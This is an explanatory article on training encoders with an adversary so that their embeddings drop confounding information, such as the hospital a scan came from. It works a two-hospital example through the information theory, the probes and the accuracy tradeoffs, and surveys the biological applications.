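# Adversarial removal of confounding information from embeddings, and conditioning the adversary on the target

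## What is confounding information in an embedding, and how is it measured?

Adversarial removal of confounding information trains a neural network so that its embedding, the internal representation of an input, helps predict one variable (the target) but contains as little information as possible about another (the confounder). A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the confounder from the embedding, and the first network is trained to make that prediction fail. The target and the confounder are often correlated, in which case training against an adversary that doesn't take the target into account also removes useful information. Conditioning the adversary on the target, for instance by supplying the target's true value, changes what the adversary penalises and therefore what information remains in the embedding.

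In the standard example, from medical imaging, two hospitals pool their scans to train a classifier for some disease. The larger part of the classifier, the encoder, turns each scan X into an embedding Z, typically a vector of several hundred numbers. A small final part then uses Z to predict the target Y, which is the diagnosis, ill or healthy. The hospital is the confounder C, a recorded variable whose information nobody wants in Z. Suppose each hospital contributes 500 scans, and 80% of the patients are ill at hospital A and 20% at hospital B.

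| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Healthy | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Hospitals use different scanners, software and routines, and these differences show in their images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to identify the hospital system from a chest radiograph. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the test images from two large American institutions. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped considerably, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital system.

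The problem persists in newer networks. Many laboratories now take their embeddings from foundation models, which are large encoders trained by others on a broad collection of images. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such models on tissue from 34 medical centres and found that all of them lacked robustness. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that took part in the work, reports that the hospital could be predicted from the embeddings with 88 to 98% accuracy. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) found a similar figure for slides of stomach tissue. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier identified the correct hospital for 91% of slides, compared with 52% for always guessing the most common hospital.

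### What goes wrong when the association changes

A classifier that ignores the patient and calls every scan from hospital A ill and every scan from hospital B healthy is right 80% of the time on the 1,000 scans above. It would be right 50% of the time if half the patients at each hospital were ill, and 20% of the time if the two hospitals' illness rates were swapped. It would have no basis for classifying scans from a third hospital. Ordinary training does not discourage this rule, because it aims to reduce error on the training data, and the rule does that.

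Zech and colleagues tested how much real networks rely on confounding information, in this case the hospital system a patient came from. They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They drew training sets of 10,000 patients from each of two hospital systems and varied only the split of pneumonia cases between them. When 5% of the patients from each system had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same two systems and 0.732 on patients from a third, in Indiana. When 9.9% had pneumonia at one system and 0.1% at the other, it scored 0.899 on the same two systems and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the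 scores there are rough, but all four of the skewed training sets produced a significant gap and the balanced one did not.

The same design gives similar results for current pathology models. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) took slides from two centres at a time and increased the association between centre and diagnosis in the training data in steps, from none to complete, while keeping it at zero in the test data. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which is 0.6 for the two hospitals in the table. Accuracy fell as the association rose in most combinations of model and dataset, but two of the six models, both trained on images together with text, lost little accuracy on one of the breast-cancer datasets.

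### Confounders, strict and loose

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020) define it as a variable that influences both the input and the output of a study in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*. In dementia research, for example, age is a confounder because it changes the brain scan and raises the risk of the disease.

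Machine-learning papers often use "confounder" more loosely. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) explicitly extends the word to any variable that creates a spurious correlation, and other papers apply it to the misleading feature itself. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends calling that feature a "shortcut" and illustrates the difference with photographs of birds. A bird's build determines both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, so the build is the confounder in the strict sense. The water in the background is a shortcut that a classifier can use to label the bird.

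The hospital falls between the two senses. It affects the scan, but it doesn't usually make people ill, and its patients may be sicker because sicker people go there. It can still affect the recorded diagnosis. Zech and colleagues note that their labelling of the Mount Sinai reports counted scans as positive more liberally than the labelling elsewhere, which may have added to the difference in pneumonia rates. The loose sense is enough for removing information from an embedding, where C is whatever recorded variable the developers want to remove. The causal relationships matter when deciding whether C should be removed.

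Three fields came to this problem separately, each with its own name for C. In domain adaptation, where a model trained on one source of data has to work on another, C is the source. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists adversarial training among the methods that succeeded there. In fairness research, C is a sensitive attribute such as sex or race, which researchers have tried to keep out of embeddings since at least 2013. Biologists had the problem earlier, and for them C is the batch a laboratory sample belongs to, because measurements differed between batches for technical reasons. ComBat, a correction that Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published for gene-expression data in 2007, estimates each batch's shift and scale and removes them. Researchers also apply it to features from brain scans, according to *Dataset-Specific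 Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026).

### Two kinds of independence

"No information about the hospital" can mean two things. Marginal independence, Z ⟂ C, requires the embedding to have the same distribution at both hospitals:

p(z | c) = p(z) for every c.

Conditional independence, Z ⟂ C | Y, requires this only among patients with the same diagnosis:

p(z | y, c) = p(z | y) for every y and c.

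Under the second condition, ill patients from A look like ill patients from B, and the same is true of healthy patients, but the two hospitals may still differ overall because A has more ill patients.

Neither condition implies the other. An embedding that contains only the diagnosis satisfies the conditional one but, with the numbers in the table above, violates the marginal one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the reverse. Suppose half the patients at each hospital are ill, and the embedding is a single bit that equals 1 when either the patient is ill or the scan comes from A, but not both. The bit alone gives no information about the hospital, but together with the diagnosis it determines the hospital exactly.

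Information theory turns both conditions into quantities. The entropy of Y measures, in bits, how uncertain the diagnosis is before anyone looks:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Half of the 1,000 patients are ill, so H(Y) = 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. Knowing the hospital leaves an 80/20 split in either case, and the remaining uncertainty is

H(Y|C) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.722 bits.

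The mutual information is I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C) ≈ 0.278 bits. It is symmetric, so it also measures how much knowing the diagnosis reduces uncertainty about the hospital, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The embedding is therefore marginally independent of the hospital when I(Z;C) = 0, and conditionally independent of it given the diagnosis when I(Z;C|Y) = 0. The conditional quantity, I(Z;C|Y) = H(C|Y) − H(C|Z,Y), is the information the embedding adds about the hospital once the diagnosis is known. When it is above zero, the embedding has within-class leakage.

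### Probes

Researchers cannot compute I(Z;C) directly for a vector of several hundred numbers, so they train a probe, a new classifier that predicts C from finished embeddings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in Z, with probes that have hidden layers and can detect more complex relationships. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing as estimating mutual information. If the probe outputs probabilities, H(C) minus the probe's average logarithmic loss in bits is a lower bound on I(Z;C), apart from sampling error.

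A probe's accuracy gives only a lower bound on how much confounding information an embedding contains. If a probe succeeds on held-out data, the information is there, but a probe may fail simply because it is too weak. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, therefore trained five probes on each embedding: a logistic regression, a set of boosted decision trees and three small neural networks. A successful probe also needs to be compared with a baseline. Belinkov lists several, including always guessing the most common value and probing a network with random weights, whose features carry a surprising amount of information.

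A successful probe does not show that the classifier uses what the probe found. The probe and the classifier's final layer are trained separately, and the final layer may give no weight to the directions in Z that the probe uses. In the stomach-slide study, for example, removing more of the hospital's signature from the embeddings lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy from 91% to below 60%, but the last part of that reduction did not improve performance on the task.

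### The label-only ceiling

Even a strong probe result may be innocent, because the diagnosis alone says something about the hospital. Draw one scan at random from A and one from B, and rank them by diagnosis, with ill above healthy. In 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of draws the scan from A is ill and the one from B healthy, and the ranking is correct. In 4% it is the wrong way round. The other 32% are ties and count half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. For any binary target and confounder the same sum gives

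AUROC = 1/2 + |β|/2,

where β is the difference in target prevalence between the two groups, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is the label-only ceiling.

He and colleagues prove that if Z ⟂ C | Y, no score computed from the embedding can exceed this ceiling. Such a score reaches 1/2 + β(a − 1/2), where a is the probability that it ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, and a cannot exceed 1. For example, an embedding that separates ill from healthy patients with an AUROC of 0.9 would predict the hospital with an AUROC of 0.74. A probe that scores above the ceiling therefore proves within-class leakage. In the data of Zech and colleagues, pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% put the ceiling at about 0.67, and a network identifies the hospital almost without error, far more accurately than the diagnosis alone could explain.

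He and colleagues studied a closer case with 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The target was a collapsed lung, and the confounder was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. About 88% of the radiographs with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without, so the ceiling was 0.886. A probe on the untreated embeddings reached 0.934.

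A probe that scores below the ceiling doesn't show whether the embedding contains information about the hospital beyond what the diagnosis provides. Suppose an embedding is one number: 0 for the ill patients of B, 2 for the healthy patients of A, and 1 for everybody else. Eight hundred of the 1,000 scans get a 1, half of them from each hospital, so the best possible probe has an AUROC of 0.68, below the ceiling of 0.80. Yet the number and the diagnosis together always identify the hospital. The example is contrived, but the problem is general, because only 32% of the A–B pairs share a diagnosis, and even ranking all of those pairs correctly changes the overall AUROC fairly little.

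A within-class probe avoids this problem by ranking ill patients only against other ill patients, and healthy patients only against other healthy patients. He and colleagues average the results over the classes, weighted by the number of pairs in each, but advise also checking each class separately because the average can hide high leakage in one of them. On the chest-tube embeddings, the within-class AUROC was 0.870, where an embedding without leakage would give 0.5. For a continuous confounder, correlation can be used instead of AUROC. Zhao and colleagues trained a probe for age on the healthy participants of an HIV study, using features from an ordinary network, and its predictions correlated with true age at 0.95. The method needs cases for every combination of class and confounder. Only 170 of the New Zealand radiographs showed a tube and no collapsed lung, so estimates for the class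 without a collapsed lung are imprecise.

If the two hospitals differ in the proportion of patients who are ill, an embedding that holds only the diagnosis still reveals something about the hospital. Suppose an encoder has learned the diagnosis perfectly and nothing else. A within-class probe on its embeddings scores 0.5, as it should, but an ordinary probe scores 0.80, and the embedding carries 0.278 bits about the hospital. If half the patients at each hospital were ill, both probes would score 0.5 on the same encoder's embeddings. Parikh and colleagues prove more generally that if the ill and healthy patients in each group look as they did before, conditional independence survives a change in prevalence, while marginal independence may not.

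## How does an adversary remove information from an embedding?

Adversarial removal tests an embedding much as a probe does, but it runs the test during training instead of afterwards and uses the result to change the encoder.

The usual setup has three networks: the encoder, a target predictor and the adversary. From the embedding Z, the predictor outputs a probability q(y|z) for each value of the target, and the adversary outputs a probability r(c|z) for each value of the confounder. The predictor and the adversary each have a log loss, which is low when they give the true value a high probability:

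L_Y = E[−log₂ q(y|z)]

L_C = E[−log₂ r(c|z)]

Here E stands for the average over the data. Training looks for a solution to

min over encoder and predictor, max over adversary, of L_Y − λL_C,

where λ is a non-negative number that the developers choose. Because the adversary's loss has a minus sign, an adversary that maximises the whole expression minimises its own loss, which means it learns to predict C as well as it can. The encoder affects both terms, and its training lowers the predictor's loss while raising the adversary's.

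In *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) gave the objective this form for particle physics, where C is an experimental condition that is not known exactly. Their adversary received the classifier's output instead of an embedding, but they note that the method also works on an intermediate layer.

### Why a higher adversary loss means less information

For any fixed encoder, the adversary's loss has two parts:

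L_C = H(C|Z) + E[KL(p(c|z) ‖ r(c|z))].

The first term, H(C|Z), is the uncertainty about C that remains given Z. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using the adversary's probabilities r instead of the true probabilities p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when r and p are equal. The best possible adversary therefore outputs the true probabilities, and its loss is H(C|Z).

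Since I(Z;C) = H(C) − H(C|Z), and H(C) depends only on the data (here, on how many scans came from each hospital), an encoder that raises the best adversary's loss by some number of bits lowers I(Z;C) by the same number. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, apply the same argument to the predictor, whose best possible loss is H(Y|Z). The whole game then reduces to finding an encoder that minimises

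H(Y|Z) − λH(C|Z).

For the two hospitals with 500 scans each, H(C) is 1 bit. If the embedding identifies the hospital, the best adversary has a loss of 0. If the embedding contains the diagnosis and nothing else, the loss is 0.722 bits. At 1 bit the adversary can do no better than a coin toss, and Z is marginally independent of the hospital. (An adversary that also receives the diagnosis pushes towards conditional independence instead.)

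In the ideal equilibrium, the predictor is as accurate as the input allows, with a loss of H(Y|X), and the adversary can do no better than output the overall proportions of the confounder C, with a loss of H(C). Louppe and colleagues prove that if both losses reach these values at once, the predictor is optimal and independent of C.

Such a solution may not exist. Xie and colleagues distinguish between confounders that are independent of the target and confounders that are correlated with it. The lighting in a photograph is independent of who is in it, so an encoder can discard the lighting and still identify the person. In that case, with enough capacity, the choice of λ makes no difference. When the target and the confounder are correlated, the two terms conflict. In the hospital example, an embedding that contains the full diagnosis cannot raise the adversary's loss above 0.722 bits.

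The derivation also assumes the best possible adversary. If the adversary is weaker, the encoder can raise L_C by increasing the adversary's own error, the second part of the loss, without removing any information from Z. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) suggests that this gap may account for some of the method's errors, and that training the adversary for longer may help.

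### One training step

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) traces the general idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on codes whose components cannot be predicted from one another. The current form comes from domain adaptation. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) developed it into a general method.

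The motivation was a theorem about classifiers trained on one source of data and applied to another. It bounds the error on the new source by the sum of the error on the old one, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two sources apart, and terms that include the error of the best single classifier for both. An encoder can reduce the measure of how well the sources can be told apart by making them harder to distinguish.

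With gradient reversal, one training step goes as follows.

1. The encoder computes Z for a small batch of inputs, and the predictor's outputs give L_Y.
2. The gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary, passes Z on unchanged. The adversary's outputs give L_C.
3. Backpropagation works out how a small change in each parameter would change the losses. The predictor and the adversary each take an ordinary step that lowers their own loss.
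4. Before the gradient of L_C reaches the encoder, the reversal layer multiplies it by −λ. The encoder adds the result to the gradient of L_Y and takes an ordinary step too.

With θ for the encoder's parameters and μ for the size of the step, the encoder's update is

θ ← θ − μ(∂L_Y/∂θ − λ ∂L_C/∂θ).

Suppose the embedding is a single number z, and the adversary estimates the probability that a scan came from hospital A as 1/(1 + e^(−wz)), where the weight w is currently 1. For a scan from A with z = 2, that probability is 88%. The gradient of the adversary's loss (in natural logarithms) with respect to z is about −0.12, so a slightly larger z would make the scan easier to recognise. Ordinary training would therefore raise z, but the reversed gradient makes the encoder lower it. The same training step raises w, which makes the adversary more sensitive to any remaining difference in z.

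The layer has no parameters to learn, so standard software can train all three networks together. The two papers apply λ slightly differently. In the 2014 version, the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ, so λ affects only the encoder. In the 2015 version, the layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and λ weights the adversary's loss, so λ also scales the adversary's updates.

Ganin and colleagues illustrated the method with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The labelled source had 150 points per crescent, and the unlabelled source had the same shapes rotated by 35 degrees. Without the adversary, a small network separated the classes in the labelled source but misclassified some of the rotated points. With the adversary, the same architecture classified every point in both sources correctly. Only the adversary's loss used the rotated points, because they had no class labels.

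The other implementation alternates between training the adversary and training the encoder and predictor. Louppe and colleagues first keep the encoder fixed and train the adversary for K steps, each on a new batch, to lower its loss. They then keep the adversary fixed and update the encoder and predictor once to lower L_Y − λL_C. Edwards and Storkey, who brought adversarial training to fairness research, used K = 1 by default. Their confounders were gender in census records and race in hospital records.

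Xie and colleagues thought alternation gave more control over the balance between the networks, but chose gradient reversal because earlier work had found it easier to optimise. They also gave C to the encoder as an extra input so that it could correct for the confounder, for instance by brightening a photograph when C indicates that it is dark. On census data, with age as the confounder, their classifier predicted savings with an accuracy of 0.844, compared with 0.813 and 0.823 for two earlier methods. A probe for age did about as well as always guessing the most common value, but this is a weak test because the probe was only a logistic regression.

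### What λ and the number of adversary steps control

Minimising H(Y|Z) − λH(C|Z) is the same as minimising H(Y|Z) + λI(Z;C), because the two differ only by the constant λH(C). Each bit of information that Z carries about the confounder therefore raises the objective as much as λ bits of uncertainty about the target.

Suppose the scans in the hospital example completely determine the diagnosis. An embedding that contains only the diagnosis then scores 0 − 0.722λ on the original objective, and a constant embedding, identical for every scan, scores 1 − λ. Lower is better, so the diagnosis-only embedding beats the constant one when λ is below about 3.6. Above that, the constant embedding scores better, even though it is useless for diagnosis.

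The best λ depends on what the classifier is for. In one of the physics experiments by Louppe and colleagues, the confounder was pileup, the extra particle collisions that a detector records along with the one of interest. Setting λ to 10 made the classifier less accurate but also less dependent on pileup, and on balance this made the search result more statistically significant.

The number of adversary steps, K, controls how close L_C stays to H(C|Z) while the encoder changes. Louppe and colleagues expected training to converge on the ideal solution, where one exists, if the adversary reaches its optimum each time and the encoder takes small enough steps, but they had no proof for any finite K.

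Too many steps can make the adversary so confident that the encoder receives very little gradient. If the weight w in the one-number example were 5 instead of 1, the adversary would give hospital A a probability of 99.995%, and the gradient with respect to z would be about 500 times smaller. An adversary that has learned nothing doesn't help either, because following its gradient does not remove the confounder. Edwards and Storkey tried skipping the adversary's updates when its accuracy was above a threshold such as 90%, and skipping the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy was below a threshold such as 60%. This sometimes improved results.

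The adversary's size also matters. The theoretical guarantee given by Ganin and colleagues requires an adversary that can represent every function the target predictor can.

### Removing a confounder without a target

Some data have no target labels, or labels that differ between studies. Without L_Y, only the adversary's term is left, and a constant embedding satisfies it perfectly, so another term has to keep the useful signal in Z.

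The usual choice is an autoencoder, which adds a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from the embedding. The objective becomes

min over encoder and decoder, max over adversary, of E‖X − X̂‖² − λL_C,

where X̂ is the rebuilt input. Edwards and Storkey's general loss has separate weights for reconstruction, dependence on C and prediction of Y, so developers can drop the reconstruction term or the prediction term.

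Reconstruction protects disease information less reliably than prediction does. Squared error rewards the encoder for keeping whatever varies most in the input, and a disease that changes only a few genes contributes little of that variation. The confounder often causes much of the variation, in which case removing it makes reconstruction worse even if it is uncorrelated with the disease.

Glastonbury, Nellåker and colleagues (2018), in *Adjusting for Confounding in Unsupervised Latent Representations of Images*, measured the effect of λ in this setting. They trained an autoencoder on microscope images of breast-cancer cells exposed to drugs, with the week of imaging (the batch) as the confounder. They then used a nearest-neighbour classifier on the embeddings of 92 drug treatments to predict each treatment's batch and mechanism of action (how the drug affects the cell).

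| | Mechanism correct | Batch correct |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 84.8% | 64.1% |
| λ = 1 | 59.8% | 42.4% |
| λ = 50 | 55.4% | 35.9% |
| Chance | 15.2% | 31.5% |

At λ = 50, the classifier identified the batch of only four more treatments than expected by chance. Most of the loss in mechanism accuracy had already occurred at λ = 1. Glastonbury and colleagues interpret that loss as a sign of how much batch information had been raising the accuracy. Some of the loss may also come from removing real biological signal that correlated with the batch, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two causes.

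### The adversarial deconfounding autoencoder

In *Adversarial deconfounding autoencoder for learning robust gene expression embeddings*, Dincer, Janizek and Lee (2020) applied this design to gene expression, the measured activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. When they trained an ordinary autoencoder on two breast-cancer datasets, 78% of the numbers in its embedding correlated significantly with which dataset a sample came from.

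AD-AE has two networks, an autoencoder and an adversary that predicts the confounder from the embedding. The autoencoder trained alone first, then the adversary trained alone, and then the two alternated, with λ set to 1. In each round, the autoencoder trained on one random batch with the adversary frozen, and the adversary trained on a full pass through the data with the autoencoder frozen. The adversary's loss can be cross-entropy for a categorical confounder or squared error for a continuous one such as age.

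The first experiment used 1,139 breast-cancer samples from five datasets, with the dataset as the confounder. Dincer and colleagues trained the autoencoder on four datasets and kept the fifth for testing. They then fitted simple linear models to the embeddings to predict each tumour's grade, which reflects how fast it grows, and whether it had oestrogen receptors, which helps determine treatment.

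They compared AD-AE with an ordinary autoencoder and with three standard corrections, including ComBat, each followed by an autoencoder. On new samples from the four training datasets, AD-AE was barely better than the others at predicting receptor status and worse than some at predicting grade. On the fifth dataset, it predicted both best. This would be expected if the other embeddings relied partly on differences between datasets, which help only when the same datasets appear again.

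The second experiment used 672 brain-tumour samples and treated sex and age as confounders in separate runs. The task was to distinguish a particularly aggressive type of tumour from a less aggressive one. For sex, classifiers trained on women's embeddings were tested on men's, and vice versa. For age, the split was between patients near the average age and patients further from it. AD-AE beat every alternative in both directions for sex. For age, it beat the ordinary autoencoder, which was the only comparison available because the other corrections could not handle a continuous confounder.

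This second test is easier than the first because the autoencoder had trained on samples from both sexes. Only the final classifier was tested on a group absent from its training data.

The evidence that the dataset label had disappeared from the breast-cancer embeddings is also limited. It consists of the adversary's chance-level performance on validation samples and a two-dimensional plot in which the datasets overlap. A newly trained probe would have been a stronger test, because the encoder had trained specifically against that adversary. The better results on the fifth dataset hold whether or not the label had disappeared.

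### Later biological systems

Other groups soon reused the design. *Large-Scale Integrative Analysis of Soybean Transcriptome Using an Unsupervised Autoencoder Model* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to 5,422 soybean samples, with data source as the confounder. In 2023, *Dual adversarial deconfounding autoencoder for joint batch-effects removal* added a second adversary so that one could predict the medical centre and the other the scanner. In 2024, *Novel multi-omics deconfounding variational autoencoders can obtain meaningful disease subtyping* adapted the design to samples with several kinds of molecular measurement.

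MOBER, a system from Novartis, changes the decoder. In *Biologically relevant integration of transcriptomics profiles from cancer cell lines*, Dimitrieva, Janssens and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which laboratory models of cancer resemble real tumours. They combined 932 cell lines, 434 human tumours grown in animals (xenografts) and 11,159 tumours from patients. The confounder was the sample's origin, which had five possible values.

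In MOBER, the decoder receives the sample's origin as well as the embedding. This eases the conflict between reconstruction and removal, because Z no longer has to encode the origin for the decoder to use it. It also lets researchers encode a cell line, change the origin label to "patient tumour", and decode the gene activity the model predicts if the sample had come from a patient.

After alignment, the patient tumours most similar to a xenograft shared its cancer type in 73% of cases, compared with 53% for cell lines. Dimitrieva and colleagues treat the mismatches as a sign of which models represent tumours poorly. This interpretation fits earlier evidence that brain-cancer cells change when they grow in a dish, but a mismatch could also be an alignment error, and the percentages alone do not show which.

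The team also trained models on cell lines to predict how readily a cancer spreads, and applied them to patients. The predictions had no significant association with disease stage when the models used the original data, but with translated data the rank correlation was 0.90 (p = 0.037). This is weak evidence, because those two values correspond to a correlation over only five points. The predictions also separated patients with better and worse survival more clearly after translation, and that comparison used far more patients.

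In *scPER*, Li, Zhou and Kalluri (2025) used the original AD-AE objective as one stage of a longer pipeline. The pipeline estimates the proportions of cell types in a tumour from a measurement of the whole tissue, using data on individual cells as a reference. The confounder was the study or tissue that the reference cells came from. For pancreatic cancer, they combined two studies with 28,255 cells in total and tested the pipeline on 100 simulated tissue samples. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.76 with the true proportions, compared with 0.58, 0.38 and 0.13 for three other methods. Those methods differ from scPER in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the adversary's contribution.

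These systems all need a record of the confounder, but *USADAE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does not. It has two encoders, one for biological signal and one for hidden confounders, and a decoder that rebuilds the input from both embeddings. The adversary receives pairs of embeddings, some from the same sample and others in which the confounder embedding comes from a different sample chosen at random. If the adversary cannot tell real pairs from shuffled ones, the two embeddings are statistically independent.

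Making the embeddings independent does not determine which one holds the biological information. USADAE therefore adds a small classifier that predicts a biological label, such as patient or healthy control, from the first embedding, and trains the encoder to improve those predictions.

Chen and colleagues tested the separation on simulated data, where they knew the true confounders. The confounder embedding explained 87% of the variance in age. The biological embedding, which should have contained nothing about age, still explained 42%.

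## Why can an adversary that ignores the target remove too much?

An adversary that receives only the embedding Z penalises everything in it that helps predict the confounder. If the confounder is correlated with the target, that includes information about the target. In the two-hospital example, suppose each scan fully determines both the diagnosis and the hospital. We can then compare three embeddings under the unconditioned objective, H(Y|Z) − λH(C|Z), where lower is better.

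| What Z contains | Uncertainty about the diagnosis (bits) | Best adversary's loss (bits) | Score | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and hospital | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnosis only | 0 | 0.722 | −0.722λ | −0.72 | −3.61 |
| Nothing (constant) | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ | 0 | −4 |

Replacing the first embedding with the second removes the hospital's signature and leaves the diagnosis intact. The best adversary still predicts the correct hospital for 80% of scans from the diagnosis alone, by predicting A for ill patients and B for healthy ones. The objective would improve by a further 0.278λ if the adversary's loss rose from 0.722 to 1 bit, but the encoder can achieve this only by making the diagnosis less certain.

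The constant embedding overtakes the diagnosis-only one at a λ of about 3.6, but it discards more information than is needed to defeat the adversary. The following embedding has three values and defeats the adversary just as completely.

| Value of Z | Scans from A | Scans from B |
|---|---|---|
| "Ill" | 100 ill | 100 ill |
| "Healthy" | 100 healthy | 100 healthy |
| "Unclear" | 300 ill | 300 healthy |

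Each embedding value has the same number of scans from each hospital, so the adversary's loss is 1 bit. The diagnosis is certain for 400 patients and 50/50 for the other 600, so the average uncertainty is 0.6 bits and the score is 0.6 − λ. This embedding beats the constant embedding at every λ and the diagnosis-only embedding once λ exceeds about 2.2.

Milder versions improve the score at even lower values of λ. In the diagnosis-only embedding, moving one ill patient from A and one healthy patient from B into "unclear" raises the uncertainty about the diagnosis by 0.002 bits and the adversary's loss by about 0.00136 bits, which improves the score if λ is above roughly 1.5. At λ = 2, the embedding with the best score has about 159 patients from each hospital in "unclear", and a classifier that uses it is right 84% of the time instead of 100%. The encoder has to recognise the hospital to build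 such an embedding, because it treats ill patients from A differently from ill patients from B.

### How much information can survive?

No marginally independent embedding can do much better. If I(Z;C) = 0, then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,C) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;Y|C) = I(Z;Y|C) ≤ H(Y|C).

The first step holds because Z carries at least as much information about the diagnosis and hospital together as about the diagnosis alone. The second is the chain rule for mutual information, the third uses the assumption, and the last holds because information about Y can't exceed the uncertainty about Y. In the example, H(Y|C) is 0.722 bits, so Z must lose at least 0.278 of the diagnosis's 1 bit, which is the amount of information the diagnosis and the hospital share.

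The three-valued embedding keeps only 0.4 bits, and no marginally independent embedding of these scans keeps more. The chain rule also explains the gap between 0.4 and 0.722. Expanding I(Z;Y,C) in the other order gives, for a marginally independent embedding,

I(Z;Y) = I(Z;Y|C) − I(Z;C|Y).

The last term, within-class leakage, is 0.322 bits here. For instance, an ill patient whose embedding is "unclear" certainly comes from A. The diagnosis-only embedding had no within-class leakage, so in this case the pressure towards marginal independence has added hospital information to Z.

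This happens whenever the embedding remains useful. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, split the difference between two groups into three parts. For the two hospitals, it becomes

p(z|A) − p(z|B) = 0.8 [p(z|ill, A) − p(z|ill, B)] + 0.2 [p(z|healthy, A) − p(z|healthy, B)] + 0.6 [p(z|ill, B) − p(z|healthy, B)].

The first two brackets compare the hospitals within a class. The third compares ill with healthy patients at B, so it measures how informative Z is about the diagnosis there. Its factor of 0.6 is the difference in prevalence between the hospitals. Marginal independence makes the left side zero for every z. If Z contains any information about the diagnosis at B, the third bracket is non-zero for some z, and the within-class differences must cancel it. In the three-valued embedding, all ill patients at B have the value "ill" but only a quarter of those at A do, and the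 terms for that value are 0.8 × (−0.75) + 0.6 × 1 = 0. If the embedding is also independent of the hospital given the diagnosis, the within-class differences are zero. The third bracket must then be zero too, so the embedding contains no information about the diagnosis.

Smola and Smola also bound how much signal an embedding can have when it satisfies neither condition exactly. For a yes-or-no decision, take the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate in either group. Multiplied by the difference in prevalence, it cannot exceed the sum of two gaps between the groups:

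- the gap in how often the classifier says yes;
- the gap in true-positive rates or in false-positive rates, whichever is larger.

If the prevalence difference is 0.6, a classifier that separates ill from healthy by 0.5 on this measure must have gaps that add up to at least 0.3. In experiments with adversarial encoders and two other kinds of encoder on income and criminal-justice data, most results had far less signal than this bound allows, so real methods can lose considerably more than the mathematics requires.

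Parikh and colleagues show the cancellation in real data, although they used a normalising flow (an invertible network with a computable probability density) rather than an adversary. They removed half the positive cases in the lower-prevalence group from a Dutch dataset. Marginal alignment then made the two groups' overall risk scores coincide by pulling the groups' scores apart within each class.

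### How many errors does this cause?

The loss of information puts a floor under the error rate. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier's predictions are independent of a binary confounder, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference in prevalence:

e_A + e_B ≥ |P(Y = 1|A) − P(Y = 1|B)|.

Let r be the proportion of patients the classifier calls ill, which is the same at both hospitals because Z is marginally independent of the hospital. Any difference between r and the true proportion of ill patients must come from classification errors. At A, 80% of patients are ill, so the error rate e_A is at least |0.8 − r|. At B, 20% are ill, so e_B is at least |r − 0.2|. Adding the two bounds shows that e_A + e_B is at least 0.6 for any r.

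Since each hospital contributed the same number of scans, the average error is at least 30% and accuracy is at most 70%. The three-valued embedding reaches this limit, since all 400 certain diagnoses and half of the 600 unclear ones are correct. Even a rule that uses only the hospital is right for 80% of these scans, which shows how much exact marginal independence reduces accuracy when the association is this strong.

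The bound allows the errors to fall at either hospital or be split between them. If the classifier calls every unclear case ill, it makes no mistakes at A and misclassifies 60% of patients at B. If it calls them all healthy, it misclassifies 60% at A and none at B. If it decides each unclear case by coin toss, the error rate is 30% at both. However it handles these cases, at least one hospital has an error rate of 30% or more.

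Overall accuracy can hide this when one group is small. Suppose 950 scans came from A and 50 from B, with the same illness rates as before. A marginally independent embedding could then allow 97% accuracy overall, with all 30 errors among the 50 patients from B.

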